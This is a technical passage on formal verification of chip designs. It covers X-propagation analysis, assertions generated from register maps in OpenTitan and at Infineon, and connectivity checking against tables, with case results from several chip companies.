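A tool can avoid some of these false alarms by treating a whole `if` statement as one operation. Under the rule in YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation*, an unknown condition makes a bit unknown only if the two branches give it incompatible values. This rule is correct for all four rows of the table.

### Choosing sources and observation points

A tool can find most X sources automatically. Siemens recommends first running its coding-rule app, which lists registers without a reset, uninitialized memories and signals with conflicting drivers. OneSpin's *Power-up and potential instability analysis* also includes divisions by zero and case statements with missing assignments. Some of these are only potential sources, but a formal engine can often determine whether they ever produce an X.

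Lint tools can find a register with no reset signal, but they can miss a reset with the wrong polarity, active at 1 when the register expects 0. Zhao and colleagues instead gave a formal tool the actual reset sequence, and it reported which registers still held unknown values at the end.

The user must decide whether to treat black boxes, the blocks whose contents the tool ignores, as sources of unknown values. Zhao and colleagues assume by default that a black box produces no unknown values, and add exceptions such as a memory whose output is unknown when the memory is not selected. This default can cause the tool to miss faults. Dehbashi, Tille and colleagues count black boxes among the X sources in *Automated Formal Verification of X Propagation with Respect to Testability Issues*, which can cause false alarms.

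The app that Zhao and colleagues used can automatically select clocks, resets, outputs and the conditions of `if` and `case` statements as observation points. An unknown clock or reset is nearly always a fault. An unknown condition is suspect because that is where X-optimism occurs.

Another automatic choice is every register that has a reset, on the principle that a register with a known value should not become unknown again. *Using Formal Techniques to Verify SoC Reset Schemes*, a poster about work at the chip company MediaTek, shows the generated assertion. In simplified form, it is:

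```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) ^my_reg !== 1'bX);
```

The `^` operator combines all the bits of the register, and its result is X if any bit is X. *Reset and Initialization the Good the Bad and the Ugly* gives examples of registers that fail such a test. In one, an X assignment in the default branch of a case statement overwrote a good value. In another, the unknown values came from a group of unreset registers that were not enabled and so had never received data.

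Outputs require more judgement. Many blocks have a data bus and a `valid` signal that tells the receiver when to read it. An unknown value on the bus is harmless while `valid` is 0, so a simple check of the bus would produce false alarms. The right properties are:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
         valid_1 == valid_2);
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
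         valid_1 |-> data_1 == data_2);
```

A tool might guess from the names that the two signals belong together, but designers agree among themselves that the receiver ignores the bus when `valid` is 0. The RTL that the tool reads may not even include the receiving block. Turpin proposed a ready-made check that lets the user specify a qualifying signal such as `valid`. He warned that adding unqualified X checks throughout existing RTL could produce a very large number of errors in simulation, 99.9% of them false.

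Where the user checks for X can also determine whether a harmless source causes a failure. Turpin describes a state machine that assigns X to the next value of a counter while the machine is idle. The counter is disabled in that state, so it never loads the X. A check on the next value would fail, but a two-copy check on the counter itself could pass because the counter never depends on the unknown value.

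Engineers may also disagree about whether an unpredictable value is acceptable. A common circuit halves a clock's frequency using a register that inverts its value on every clock edge. Without a reset, the register may start at either 0 or 1. Many publications call this harmless, but Zhao and colleagues argue that the starting value matters if later registers respond to the falling edge of the slower clock. A two-copy check would fail on the divided clock, and someone would have to look at the rest of the chip to decide whether the starting value matters there.

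### Setting the reset sequence and tracing failures

The user also supplies the reset sequence, which is the order in which the resets activate and how long each one lasts. Some designs reset only part of their registers in hardware and rely on software for the rest, as *Finding reset nondeterminism in RTL designs* (2010) describes. If the user leaves out the software's writes, the app reports registers as unknown that would be known in practice. If the sequence includes a write that the real software doesn't make, the app can miss a fault.

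When an assertion fails, the user needs to find where the X started. Cadence's app shows the path from source to destination, and Synopsys lets users trace a failed property back to its source in a circuit diagram and in waveforms. In a two-copy check, an engineer can trace the mismatched signals back to the first point where the copies differ. Cadence also lets the user add constraints during debugging to see whether a suspected cause explains the failure before changing the RTL.

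The user can then add a reset, correct the faulty index, block the unknown value before it reaches sensitive logic, or record that it does no harm. OneSpin lets the user specify conditions under which an X is allowed. These exceptions carry the same risk as waivers in the coding-rule apps.

### Results at Broadcom, Infineon and ARM

The clearest success in Zhao and colleagues' paper was with a power controller for a four-core processor. The team had already run extensive random simulations. A reset analysis found four registers that were unknown for just one clock cycle after reset ended, and one of them looked suspicious. After a few minutes of setup, the X-propagation app quickly reported several failures, all caused by that register.

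The register fed a condition in a state machine. In simulation, the unknown condition always kept the machine in its power-on state for that first cycle, but in silicon the machine could have jumped to either of two other states. The team found the fault before manufacture.

The second case began with a fault in a finished chip. An audio block with 16 data channels had gained a seventeenth, channel 16, and the system hung whenever that channel was in use. The block had 17 request signals, numbered 0 to 16, but an index could reach 17 and read out of range. In simulation, the unknown request sent the state machine back to idle, so the tests passed, but in silicon the machine could stay in a different state.

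Zhao and colleagues then tested which methods would have caught the fault. Rerunning the channel 16 tests with the simulator's X-propagation mode found it, as did running the formal app on the small module that contained it. On the whole audio block, with a two-hour limit, the app reported no failures and only bounded proofs, which a team unaware of the fault could easily have taken for a good result. A check for out-of-range indexes quickly found the fault in the whole block, so the paper recommends running such checks first and using the results to decide where to look for spreading unknown values.

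The company avoided a new version of the chip by having software disable channel 16. The team added constraints describing what the software would do and reran the X-propagation app on the small module, and this time the app proved every assertion. The result supports the workaround for this module, provided that the software keeps the channel off.

Dehbashi and colleagues give more detailed numbers for four hardware cores from the chip company Infineon. They studied the test manufacturers run on finished chips, in which a tester loads patterns into special registers called scan flip-flops. The chip compresses the responses into a short signature, which a single unpredictable bit can corrupt. The X sources therefore include registers whose settings differ from chip to chip. For each scan flip-flop in the three smaller cores, the tool generated an assertion that the flip-flop never captures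 an X.

| Core | Gates | Checks | Proved | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,462 | 248 | 16 | 0 | 232 |
| 2 | 6,892 | 407 | 32 | 0 | 375 |
| 3 | 12,912 | 789 | 0 | 166 | 623 |
| 4 | 221,671 | 189 | 2 | 0 | 187 |

Of the 1,633 checks, 87% were inconclusive. The engine spent at most 10 seconds on each check for the two smallest cores, 60 seconds for the third and 300 seconds for the largest, so longer runs might have settled more of them. On the third core, none of the inconclusive checks went past 20 clock cycles. Dehbashi and colleagues call the 166 failures on that core pessimistic, because they had not restricted the inputs and registers to values that occur in a real system.

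Results were better for the outputs of the three smaller cores. The engine proved 308 of 659 checks and refuted 22, leaving half inconclusive.

Reducing the size of the problem can help. In the largest Infineon core, the team checked only the 189 of 6,775 scan flip-flops that an X source could affect directly, and turned irrelevant modules into black boxes. At ARM, Turpin's colleagues removed more than 5,500 X assignments from a processor core. A formal check for unreachable code then took less than two hours instead of a weekend.

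Semiconductor Engineering's *User Case Study* describes a similar reduction at an unnamed company in Asia that was four weeks from sending its chip to be manufactured. The chip had seven power domains, which are areas it can switch on and off separately. The team included only two of them in the X-propagation run and replaced the power controller, which it had already verified, with a simpler model. The app found several unwanted X sources, but the article doesn't report how many or whether any would have made the chip fail.

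## Checking registers against a register map

A register that resets to the wrong value can pass every check described so far, because no general rule determines the correct value. Register apps read that value from the register map. The three vendors' generators are closed source, but the OpenTitan project has written its own and made the code public.

### Control and status registers

Software can access only a minority of the registers in a chip, called control and status registers. The processor reads and writes them at fixed addresses, much as it does with memory. OpenTitan's UART, a block that sends and receives data over a serial line, has 13 of them. Software turns on the transmitter by writing to the CTRL register and checks the block's state by reading STATUS. Each register has an offset, its distance in bytes from the block's starting address, and consists of fields of one or more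 bits.

Programmers write driver software from the map, often before the chip exists. If the RTL places a field one bit away from its position in the map, the driver changes the wrong setting. Each register is easy to design, but a large chip can have thousands, with varying access rules. OpenTitan's *Register Tool* lists nine kinds of software access and four kinds of hardware access. One less obvious kind is write-one-to-clear, where writing 1 to a bit clears it and writing 0 leaves it unchanged. Designers use it for flags that report events, so that software can clear one flag without changing the others in the same register.

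Besides spreadsheets and IP-XACT, companies write register maps in SystemRDL, a language designed for registers. OpenTitan uses Hjson, a variant of JSON that is easier to write by hand. The formats hold much the same information under different names. For example, write-one-to-clear is `oneToClear` in IP-XACT, `woclr` in SystemRDL and `rw1c` in OpenTitan's files.

An entry for an imaginary timer could look like this in OpenTitan's format, without the field descriptions:

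```
{ name: "TIMER",
  desc: "Limit and status of a timer",
  regwen: "TIMER_REGWEN",
  fields: [
    { bits: "7:0", name: "LIMIT",
      swaccess: "rw",   hwaccess: "hro", resval: "16" },
    { bits: "8",   name: "BUSY",
      swaccess: "ro",   hwaccess: "hwo" },
    { bits: "9",   name: "DONE",
      swaccess: "rw1c", hwaccess: "hrw" }
  ]
}
```

Software can read and write `LIMIT`, which starts at 16, while the hardware can only read it. `BUSY` is read-only for software, and the hardware writes it. The hardware sets `DONE` when the timer finishes, and software clears it by writing 1. The `regwen` line names a lock register. Software can write to `TIMER` only while the lock bit is 1. Once software clears that bit, it can't change `TIMER` until the next reset.

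An app could generate these properties from the entry:

```systemverilog
// Reset value
$fell(rst) |-> limit == 16

// Read after write
wr && unlocked |=> limit == $past(wdata[7:0])
rd |-> rdata[7:0] == limit

// Read-only: BUSY changes only when hardware writes it
!hw_busy_we |=> busy == $past(busy)

// Write one to clear
wr && unlocked && !hw_done_we |=> done == $past(done && !wdata[9])

// Write-enable lock
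wr && !unlocked |=> limit == $past(limit)
```

Here `wr` and `rd` are true when the block accepts a write or a read at this register's address, and the signals ending in `_we` are true when the hardware writes to a field. The arrow `|=>` requires the right side to hold one clock cycle after the left side, and `$past` gives a value from the previous cycle.

Even a complete map leaves some behaviour unspecified. `rw1c` doesn't determine the result if the timer finishes in the same cycle as software clears `DONE`, so the write-one-to-clear property applies only when the hardware isn't writing to that field. OpenTitan's engineers had to decide a similar case for fields that clear when software reads them. According to a comment in the RTL shown in OpenTitan's *Module Definition*, software receives the value the hardware has just written, and the register still goes to 0. An app can check such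 a case only if somebody has programmed the decision into its generator.

### The OpenTitan template

OpenTitan's generator is a Python script that reads the map and fills in a template. In OpenTitan's *gen fpv*, the script produces one module of assertions for each bus interface of a block. The template is a single file (OpenTitan, 2019), and its June 2021 version is short enough to follow from start to finish.

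The timer properties above refer to signals inside the block, but the template uses only the bus. Each exchange on the bus consists of a request and a response, and a source number links the two. When the block accepts a request, the generated code records the address and, for a write, the data. When the block answers the write without an error, the code copies the data into `exp_vals`, an array that holds one expected value per register. In simplified form:

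```systemverilog
// The block accepts a write request
pending.addr <= normalized_addr;
pending.data <= request_data & byte_mask;

// The block answers the write without an error
exp_vals[index] <= pending.data;
```

At reset, each expected value becomes the reset value from the map. When the block later returns data for a read, an assertion compares that data with the expected value.

The UART's CTRL register makes a good example. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* gives it the offset 0x10, the reset value 0 and the mask 0xffff03f7. The prefix 0x marks a number in base 16, in which each digit stands for four bits. The mask has a 1 for every bit that belongs to a field and a 0 for the unused bits, which are bit 3 and bits 10 to 15. With shorter signal names, the assertion is:

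```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  response_valid && read_pending && pending_addr == 6'h10 |->
    response_error ||
    (response_data & 32'hffff03f7) == (exp_ctrl & 32'hffff03f7));
```

Suppose software writes 1 to all 32 bits. The expected value is then 0xffffffff, but the register doesn't store the unused bits, so a read returns 0xffff03f7. Applying the mask to both values removes the difference, so the assertion passes. If the RTL failed to store bit 7, the read would return 0xffff0377 and the assertion would fail. The assertion also checks the reset value, since the expected value is 0 until the first write.

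The assertion accepts any read that ends in an error, so a block that answered every read with an error would pass. The mask also hides the unused bits, so the assertion would miss a fault that made one of them read as 1.

The template also assumes that a block rejects any write that misses part of a field. A write on this bus may cover only some of a register's four bytes, but the template replaces the whole expected value, setting the omitted bytes to 0. If a block accepted a write to part of a field and kept the other bytes, the assertion would fail even though the design worked properly.

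To make the proofs faster, the template assumes that source numbers never exceed 10, so the proofs don't cover requests with higher numbers. A register's contents shouldn't depend on which source wrote them, so the assumption is reasonable, but the engine hasn't checked it.

### Registers that the template skips

The 2021 version checks a field only if software can both read and write it, the hardware cannot write to its register, and no lock protects it. It excludes registers that hardware can write because the array of expected values records only what software has written. For example, when a byte arrives on the serial line and the UART updates STATUS, the template cannot compute the new value without a description of how a UART works, which the map does not contain.

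OpenTitan's simulation tests, which write random values to registers and read them back, have the same problem. One register in the block that controls the chip's pins records which event woke the chip from sleep. The hardware sets it, so the tests couldn't predict its value, and OpenTitan's *[dv, chip] Fix for CSR RW test* excluded it. Srikrishna Iyer's *[chip, dv] Fix assertion error in CSR RW tests* later removed that exclusion and instead stopped the tests from writing to a register that enables detection of these events. This removed two kinds of error, while the earlier fix had removed only one.

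The restriction on locks no longer applies. An OpenTitan change log has an entry from about early 2022 for checking registers with locks. The results appear in OpenTitan's *Module Definition*, an August 2024 simulation report on the chip's debug module. One of the module's registers, LATE_DEBUG_ENABLE, has a lock bit, according to OpenTitan's *Registers*. The simulator evaluated the generated assertion for that register about 114.5 million times. The block was answering a read of the register in 10,537 of those evaluations, and the data was correct every time.

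Hardware can also control a lock. In that case the common register tests are not enough, and OpenTitan's *cheriot testplan* calls for a separate test.

The restriction on hardware writes was still in place after the change to locks, since it appears in the code that Cindy Chen, in *[fpv/csr] Check d_error when addr is OOB*, modified soon afterwards. Chen, who wrote most of the template, added an assertion that a request to an address outside the map must eventually receive an error. A later simulation report from OpenTitan lists five generated assertions for the UART: the address check and four for its 13 registers. Some of the registers without one are write-only and cannot be read back, but the rest include STATUS and the register that holds received data, which are central to the block's job.

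Only one of the five UART assertions had a real success in that simulation, meaning that its condition arose and the check passed. The simulation gave no evidence about whether the design satisfies the other four.

### Faults in the generator

The generator itself has had faults. In July 2020, Chen, in *[fpv/tool] update csr_autogen_tool*, reorganized it and extended the checks to more kinds of register. Soon afterwards, OpenTitan's nightly tests showed that most of the generated assertions were unreachable and so checked nothing. In early August, Chen, in *[fpv] fix fpv csr assert*, traced the problem to the form of the address and fixed it.

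The map gives each register's offset within its block, but a request on the bus carries a full address. If the UART starts at 0x40000000, a request for CTRL has the address 0x40000010. The upper part of the address selects the block, and the last two bits select a byte within the register. The repaired generator normalizes the address by removing the upper part and setting the last two bits to 0. For CTRL, the result is 0x10, which matches the offset in the map.

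Chen's message doesn't include the old comparison, but a small mistake could cause this kind of fault. The UART's offsets fit in six bits. If a generator dropped the last two bits without replacing them with zeros, it would be left with a four-bit number, which can't exceed 15. CTRL's offset is 16 in decimal, so the comparison would never be true and the assertion for CTRL would never apply. The same would happen to every register with a higher offset.

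Chen also corrected the write-one-to-clear rule. If two flags hold the binary value 11 and software writes 01, the result should be 10, because the 1 clears its flag and the 0 leaves the other unchanged. The old rule did not capture the effect of writing 0. Chen fixed this and two other rules while running the assertions on existing blocks. The faulty address comparison may have hidden such errors, because an assertion cannot fail if it never applies.

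In September 2020, Chen, in *[fpv/csr_assert] add csr support for regwen*, dealt with blocks whose generated code didn't compile because it couldn't read the lock registers. Two blocks still failed to compile after the change, one because the hardware could write to an enable register and the other because a lock register was read-only.

A later fault involved shadowed registers, which take a new value only after software has written it twice. The template assumes one write is enough, so the generator should have skipped these registers, but it didn't. Chen, in *[sva/keymgr] Fix csr assertion error*, added the missing exclusion after assertions failed in the block that manages cryptographic keys.

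By June 2021 the template had become simpler and no longer checked write-one-to-clear fields at all, so the rule Chen had repaired the year before was gone. A user who knew only that OpenTitan generates register assertions would not have known about either change.

An engineer could notice all of these faults from symptoms such as unreachable assertions or failures on working blocks, but an assertion that is too weak just passes. The check on illegal addresses appears to be too weak. A map can include a window, a range of addresses that leads to something other than registers, such as a memory. OpenTitan's *Register Tool* describes a window of 64 words as 256 bytes long, or 4 bytes per word. The template in Chen's commit multiplies the number of words by 8, so it treats the next 256 bytes as legal too. If nothing follows the window in the map, the block could accept requests to those addresses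 and the assertion would still pass.

A generator therefore needs tests to confirm that its assertions pass on a correct block and fail on one where an engineer has deliberately inserted a fault. For the window, the faulty block would accept an address just past the end. These tests are worthwhile because an error in a template affects every block that uses it, and correcting the template fixes the problem for all of them.

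### When the design and its checks come from the same map

OpenTitan generates more than assertions from its register maps. OpenTitan's *Register generator reggen and regtool* shows three commands that take the same file, `uart.hjson`, and produce the UART's register RTL, a simulation model of the registers, and the formal assertions. The tool can also produce documentation and header files for C software. When someone changes the map, they can regenerate all these files from it. Many engineers consider it good practice to work from a single source in this way. A documentation guide from opencehardware, for example, recommends it for register documentation.

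But an error in the map also affects everything generated from it. If an engineer enters the reset value 1 where the architect wanted 0, the RTL resets the register to 1 and the assertion requires 1, so the proof succeeds.

A missing lock is more serious. LATE_DEBUG_ENABLE controls debug access to a security chip, and its lock lets software block later changes to it. If the map's author forgot the line that names the lock, the generated RTL would accept writes to the register at any time. The property generator would treat the register as an ordinary read-write register and produce an assertion that every accepted write takes effect. That assertion would pass, and no other generated assertion would check for a lock.

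Some errors in a map do little harm because the software uses the same map. If the map's author swaps two control bits, the swap appears in both the RTL and the C header files, so a new driver works normally. The swap causes trouble only when something outside the map depends on the original order, such as an older driver or a published standard.

The documents that accompany a map can also be wrong. OpenTitan's *Register Tool* says that a lock register should be write-one-to-clear, but Chen's September 2020 message treats write-zero-to-clear as the normal type. Software that wrote the wrong value would leave the register unlocked. Generated assertions can't show which type the architect intended, so someone has to compare the map with the security requirements or ask the architect.

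In OpenTitan (2019), the RTL template and the assertion template use the same register map and get their registers from the same Python code. If that code calculated an offset incorrectly, the RTL and the assertion would both use the wrong address, and the check would miss the error. The check can only catch errors introduced in the templates or later.

The checks are still useful, because a correct map doesn't guarantee correct RTL. The RTL template may have a bug that affects only an unusual combination of options. An engineer may edit a generated file by hand, or change the map and forget to regenerate the RTL. A project can also have more than one map for the same block. Chen's commit on illegal addresses switched the assertions for OpenTitan's reset manager from the block's own map to one generated for a particular chip. If the RTL and the assertions come from different maps, a proof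 can fail wherever the maps differ.

The checks can also find faults in the connection between the register block and the bus, if the RTL under test includes it. They don't test whether CTRL's outputs reach the right parts of the UART, and OpenTitan keeps separate tables for connections between blocks.

### A register generator at Infineon

Infineon has tested how many such bugs remain in a register generator that engineers already use. Zhang, Olmos and Naik (2024), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Highly-Configurable Register Generator*, studied an in-house tool that reads an XML register map and produces RTL for the registers and their bus interface. The tool has 41 options, including one that runs the registers on a different clock from the bus. Infineon had previously checked the tool's output by simulation, using a test set-up that engineers had to adapt for each configuration.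 Adapting the set-up, debugging it and getting all the tests to pass took about 20 person-days per configuration.

Zhang and colleagues wrote a second generator that turns the same map and options into formal properties. They cover reads and writes over the bus, the errors that should follow forbidden accesses, and the requirement that a register keep its value when nothing writes to it. Register blocks suit formal engines because most operations finish within a few clock cycles, so the engine rarely has to search long sequences.

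They also cover writes by the hardware, which OpenTitan's template skips. Infineon's generated registers have input signals that carry the hardware's new value and the command to store it. In simplified form, a property for such a write could be:

```systemverilog
hw_write_enable |=> register_value == $past(hw_value)
```

The property requires no knowledge of what the surrounding block does, because the engine tries every value of the two inputs. Proving the property shows that the register stores whatever the hardware sends. The map can't be used to check whether the hardware sends the right value, because that depends on the rest of the design.

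Some of the registers have built-in fault detection for use in cars and must connect to a controller that collects their alarms. A register with a faulty alarm connection can still be read and written correctly, so Zhang and colleagues added separate properties for these connections.

Writing the property generator took about 80 person-days. After that, each configuration took 3 person-days, including debugging, discussions with designers and documentation. This saved 17 person-days per configuration, so by the fifth configuration the total time saved exceeds the time spent writing the generator. Some options conflict, and there are too many combinations to try them all, so Zhang and colleagues worked out with the designers which options affect one another. They checked the valid combinations of those and tested the others individually.

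For one automotive project's register map and options, the formal properties reached 100% code coverage, a measure of how much of the RTL the checks exercise. The simulation tests reached less with the same waivers. Zhang and colleagues say simulation could also have reached full coverage, but adapting the tests would have taken longer than the project allowed.

The work uncovered 11 new bugs, although simulation had already verified the generator:

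| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Connections of the fault-detecting registers | 3 |
| Errors in the specification | 2 |
| Access rules | 2 |
| Passing data between clocks | 1 |
| Reset values, and RTL that did not compile | 3 |

In one of the access bugs, the block couldn't report a bus error when its registers ran on several clocks. The reset-value problem affected read-only registers in one special configuration. Checking against the shared map can catch both faults, because the map was right and the RTL generator mishandled it.

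The total of 11 bugs overstates what the properties found. A separate clock-crossing tool found the bug in passing data between clocks, and RTL that doesn't compile fails before any proof begins. Without those and the two specification errors, six or seven remain. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the specification errors. The properties alone would not have revealed a wrong value in the XML map if the RTL had used the same value, but the engineers had also spent weeks discussing the intended behaviour with the designers.

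## Checking connections against a table

A register block can pass every check against its map even if one of its outputs goes to the wrong part of the chip. Connection apps look for this kind of mistake. The user supplies a connection table, which Siemens' *Questa Check Connect* describes as a spreadsheet that people and machines can read, and the app turns each row into a property.

Large chips combine blocks from many teams and suppliers, and the paths between blocks often contain logic. For example, a chip has fewer pins than external signals, so several blocks share a pin through a multiplexer. Ju's *Connecting the Dots* describes a 32-bit port at a Cadence customer where each bit comes from one of up to 256 signals, which makes up to 8,192 possible connections for that port.

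To test a connection in simulation, engineers can force a value onto one end and observe the other, but each connection needs its own test code. Ju's customer tested only an arbitrary subset of its connections this way. Watching the two ends during normal operation is less reliable. Ranerup and Handover point out in *Using Formal Verification to Exhaustively Verify SoC Assemblies* that two signals may change at the same time without being connected, because other signals can affect them.

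### Writing the table and generating the properties

Suppose a chip has a UART that shares pad 7, one of the chip's external contacts, with another serial block called SPI. The table could include these rows:

| Name | Source | Destination | Condition | Delay in cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `uart_reset` | `rstmgr.rst_uart` | `uart.rst` | None | 0 |
| `uart_pad` | `uart.tx` | `pad7.out` | `sel == 1` | 0 |
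| `timer_irq` | `timer.done` | `cpu.irq` | None | 2 |

The reset is a plain wire. The UART's output reaches the pad only when `sel` is 1, and SPI uses the pad when `sel` is 0. The timer's signal passes through two registers on its way to the processor. An app could generate these properties:

```systemverilog
// Direct
assert property (@(posedge clk) uart.rst == rstmgr.rst_uart);

// Conditional
assert property (@(posedge clk) sel == 1 |-> pad7.out == uart.tx);

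// Delayed by two clock cycles
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
         ##2 cpu.irq == $past(timer.done, 2));
```

In the last property, `##2` makes the engine wait two cycles, so that `$past` has an earlier value to refer to.

Ikram, DErrico and colleagues, in *Connectivity and Beyond*, a set of slides from the chip company Marvell, give a single template for all three kinds of connection:

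```systemverilog
enable [*hold] |-> destination == $past(source, delay)
```

The `hold` value is the number of consecutive cycles the condition must have been true. It matters when a path has both a condition and a delay. Suppose a register follows the pad multiplexer, so the UART's bit arrives one cycle late. Just after `sel` changes from 0 to 1, the register still holds a bit from SPI. The property should therefore apply only when `sel` has been 1 for two cycles.

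Jasper's own table format puts the condition on a separate line:

```
CONNECTION, uart_pad, uart, tx, pad7, out
COND_EXPR, sel == 1'b1
CONNECTION, spi_pad, spi, out, pad7, out
COND_EXPR, sel == 1'b0
```

Each input of a multiplexer needs its own entry, according to a reply to the user sraghapx in *Jasper connectivity check*. For a delayed connection, sraghapx had written an entry with no condition, but Jasper applied a condition from earlier in the file. An unintended condition weakens the check because the engine ignores every cycle in which the condition is false.

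Large tables need shorthand. Ranerup and Handover describe work at ST-Ericsson, a maker of mobile phone chips, where 10,000 properties could have filled 100,000 lines of code. The engineers wrote short entries instead. One entry listed two blocks, six ports on each and a condition, and a script expanded it into six conditional assertions.

Qualcomm's chips often have hundreds of thousands of connections. *Framework for Automated Connectivity Checks for core and SOCs* (Tapadar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that specify these connections with wildcards. If the destination is `*_clk`, the source must reach every port whose name ends in `_clk`, while `+_clk` requires only one such port. The `+` rule is easy to write but weak, because a clock that should reach two ports still passes if it reaches only one. Qualcomm checks these rules by tracing the structure of the design, and uses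 formal engines on individual blocks. OneSpin's *Connectivity specification and verification for multi-billion-gate chips* advertises an app that expands similar rules into a full table, for chips with more than a million connections.

### Signals stuck at 0 or 1

The engine can prove the property for a direct connection even when no wire joins the two signals. Suppose an engineer ties off `uart.rst`, temporarily setting it to a constant 0, because the reset manager isn't ready, and the unfinished reset manager also holds its output at 0. If nobody replaces the constants, the property compares 0 with 0 and the engine proves it. Ranerup and Handover describe mistaken tie-offs as a common error.

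Two cover properties close the gap:

```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk) $rose(uart.rst));
cover property (@(posedge clk) $fell(uart.rst));
```

`$rose` is true when a signal has just changed from 0 to 1, and `$fell` when it has just changed from 1 to 0. If `uart.rst` is stuck at 0, the app reports both properties as unreachable. If both changes can occur and the two ends are always equal, the source must change too.

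These checks don't work for the shared pad, because SPI can make the pad rise and fall while `sel` is 0. Requiring `sel` to be 1 at the moment of the change is still not enough. Suppose the multiplexer's UART input and `uart.tx` are both stuck at 0. If SPI is sending a 1 when `sel` changes from 0 to 1, the pad falls from 1 to 0, so the cover property for a fall succeeds without any signal from the UART. The condition therefore has to stay the same during the change:

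```systemverilog
cover property (@(posedge clk)
         sel && $stable(sel) && $rose(pad7.out));
cover property (@(posedge clk)
         sel && $stable(sel) && $fell(pad7.out));
```

`$stable(sel)` is true when `sel` has the same value as in the previous cycle. With `sel` at 1 in both cycles, only the UART's input can change the pad, so both properties are unreachable if that input is stuck.

A block's reset may have several sources, such as a power-on circuit, a pin and software, so the reset doesn't always equal any one of them. Ranerup and Handover instead write one property per source, which requires the block's reset to be active whenever that source is active. These properties leave a similar gap, because a block that is permanently in reset satisfies all of them. A cover property for the end of reset would reveal the fault.

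Ranerup and Handover considered writing the toggle checks as assertions, but an assertion that a signal must eventually change can be harder to prove and debug. Users don't always have to write the cover properties themselves; Cadence's Incisive Formal Verifier, the tool in Ju's study, had a setting for them.

ST-Ericsson's spreadsheet recorded which ports should be unconnected or fixed at 0, so that engineers could tell an intended tie-off from a mistake.

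### Proving connections across a whole chip

Formal engines usually can't handle an entire chip, but each connection property depends on only a small part of the logic and a few clock cycles. To check `uart_pad`, the engine can work backwards from `pad7.out` to the multiplexer, whose inputs are `sel`, `uart.tx` and the SPI output. It can stop there and let all three bits take any value. Of the eight combinations, four have `sel` at 1, and in all four the pad equals `uart.tx`, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't depend on how the UART produces its output or how software sets `sel`, because it covers every value those signals could have. For `timer_irq`, the engine has to follow two registers over three clock edges.

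Yang, Das and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Connections at SoC-level*, tested this on a MediaTek chip with about 64 million register bits. General property checking with no black boxes produced no result in 24 hours. A purely structural search for paths finished in two hours but couldn't detect paths that exist but are blocked. The connection app in VC Formal settled every check, and a newer version that simplifies the design automatically was faster:

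| Connections checked | Proved | Failed | Earlier version | With automatic simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173,981 resets | 103,971 | 70,010 | 35 hours | 40 minutes |
| 25,000 resets | 23,241 | 1,759 | 4 hours | 12 minutes |
| 1 reset | 1 | 0 | 8 hours | 3 minutes |
| 4,732 pads | 4,731 | 1 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 447 pads | 441 | 6 | 5.6 hours | 3.4 hours |

Yang and colleagues don't explain the 70,010 failures. For resets, they took the destinations from the registers in the design, not from a table that someone had written. Some failures may therefore involve registers that this reset is not supposed to reset, and an engineer would have to separate those from real faults.

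Whole-chip runs don't always succeed. At Marvell, VC Formal finished on three parts of a chip in 9 minutes to 3 hours, but did not reach a result on a fourth part with 2,400 connections.

ST-Ericsson simplified its proofs further by treating all clocks as identical, so the team did not have to set up about 200 clocks individually. This is reasonable for a data signal if only the path matters, not the exact timing. It would be a mistake when checking the clock wiring itself, because a block connected to the wrong clock would pass. For those checks, Ranerup and Handover recommend an artificial clock that runs at least twice as fast as the clock under test, so that the engine can compare both the high and low phases of the tested clock.

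### Choosing black boxes

Engineers can reduce the logic further by turning blocks into black boxes. At ST-Ericsson, the tool did this automatically for memories and clock generators because it couldn't analyse their simulation models. Users could also black-box any block that contained no part of the connections under test.

Ranerup and Handover say that extra black boxes can cause false failures but not false proofs, because a proof has to hold whatever values the black box produces. This is true of assertions but not of cover properties. If the UART is a black box, the engine can make `uart.tx` rise and fall freely, so the toggle checks on the pad succeed even if a mistake inside the UART holds its output at 0. These checks can therefore only detect tie-offs outside the black boxes.

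Ju's customer had trouble with false failures. Many of the failures came from errors in the list of black boxes, which the engineers wrote by hand, and these errors seemed to occur on larger designs. For example, if someone mistakenly lists the block that contains the pad multiplexer, `pad7.out` can take any value, and the engine immediately finds a case where it differs from `uart.tx`. The customer asked for better information on which black box caused a failure. Cadence now says Jasper chooses black boxes for connection checks automatically.

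Verification Academy's *How Microsemi Uses Questa Formal Connectivity Check to Improve Quality and Productivity* recommends starting with a short trial on a few connections whose results are already known, to confirm that the app passes and fails them correctly.

### Finding the cause of a failure

*ConnChecker* (Do, Nguyen and Luu, 2026) divides failed connection checks at Infineon into three groups. In the first, a usable path exists, but the table is wrong, the RTL has a bug or an assumption is missing. In the second, there is no path. In the third, something blocks the path, such as a gate with one input fixed at 0.

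Their program, ConnChecker, runs Jasper to determine the group and then looks for the break. If a path exists, the program splits it into segments and checks each separately. If there is no path, it traces back from the destination to find signals that nothing drives. Do and colleagues tried it on 36 selected failures from a radar sensor and a car microcontroller. Debugging a path with 40 or more segments took about 20 to 30 minutes by hand and 5 to 8 minutes with ConnChecker. On the shortest paths, ConnChecker sometimes saved no time.

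If several paths join the same two signals, an engineer still has to decide which one the designer intended. An engineer also has to decide whether to change the RTL or the table. Tapadar and colleagues say that this becomes difficult late in a project, when it requires people from several design and verification teams.

### Results at ST-Ericsson

The modem in the ST-Ericsson study had about 50 blocks and 400 memories. The team had written complex simulation tests that tried to toggle every signal between blocks. It then switched to proofs in Mentor's Questa formal tool and used its own scripts to generate the properties. One subsystem had a spreadsheet of 3,500 connections. The RTL was also generated from this spreadsheet, so, as with register maps, the check could catch only errors introduced later.

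The totals for two subsystems, in normal operation and in the modes for testing finished chips, were:

| Subsystem and mode | Assertions from scripts alone | Assertions from scripts, then edited | Assumptions written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, normal | 3,500 | 800 | 130 |
| I, test | 1,600 | 300 | 0 |
| II, normal | 6,500 | 0 | 75 |

Scripts alone produced 91% of the 12,700 assertions. The others needed editing because the specifications lacked information or had too many special cases. Engineers wrote all 205 assumptions by hand, partly to skip the chip's long start-up sequence and to keep normal and test modes apart.

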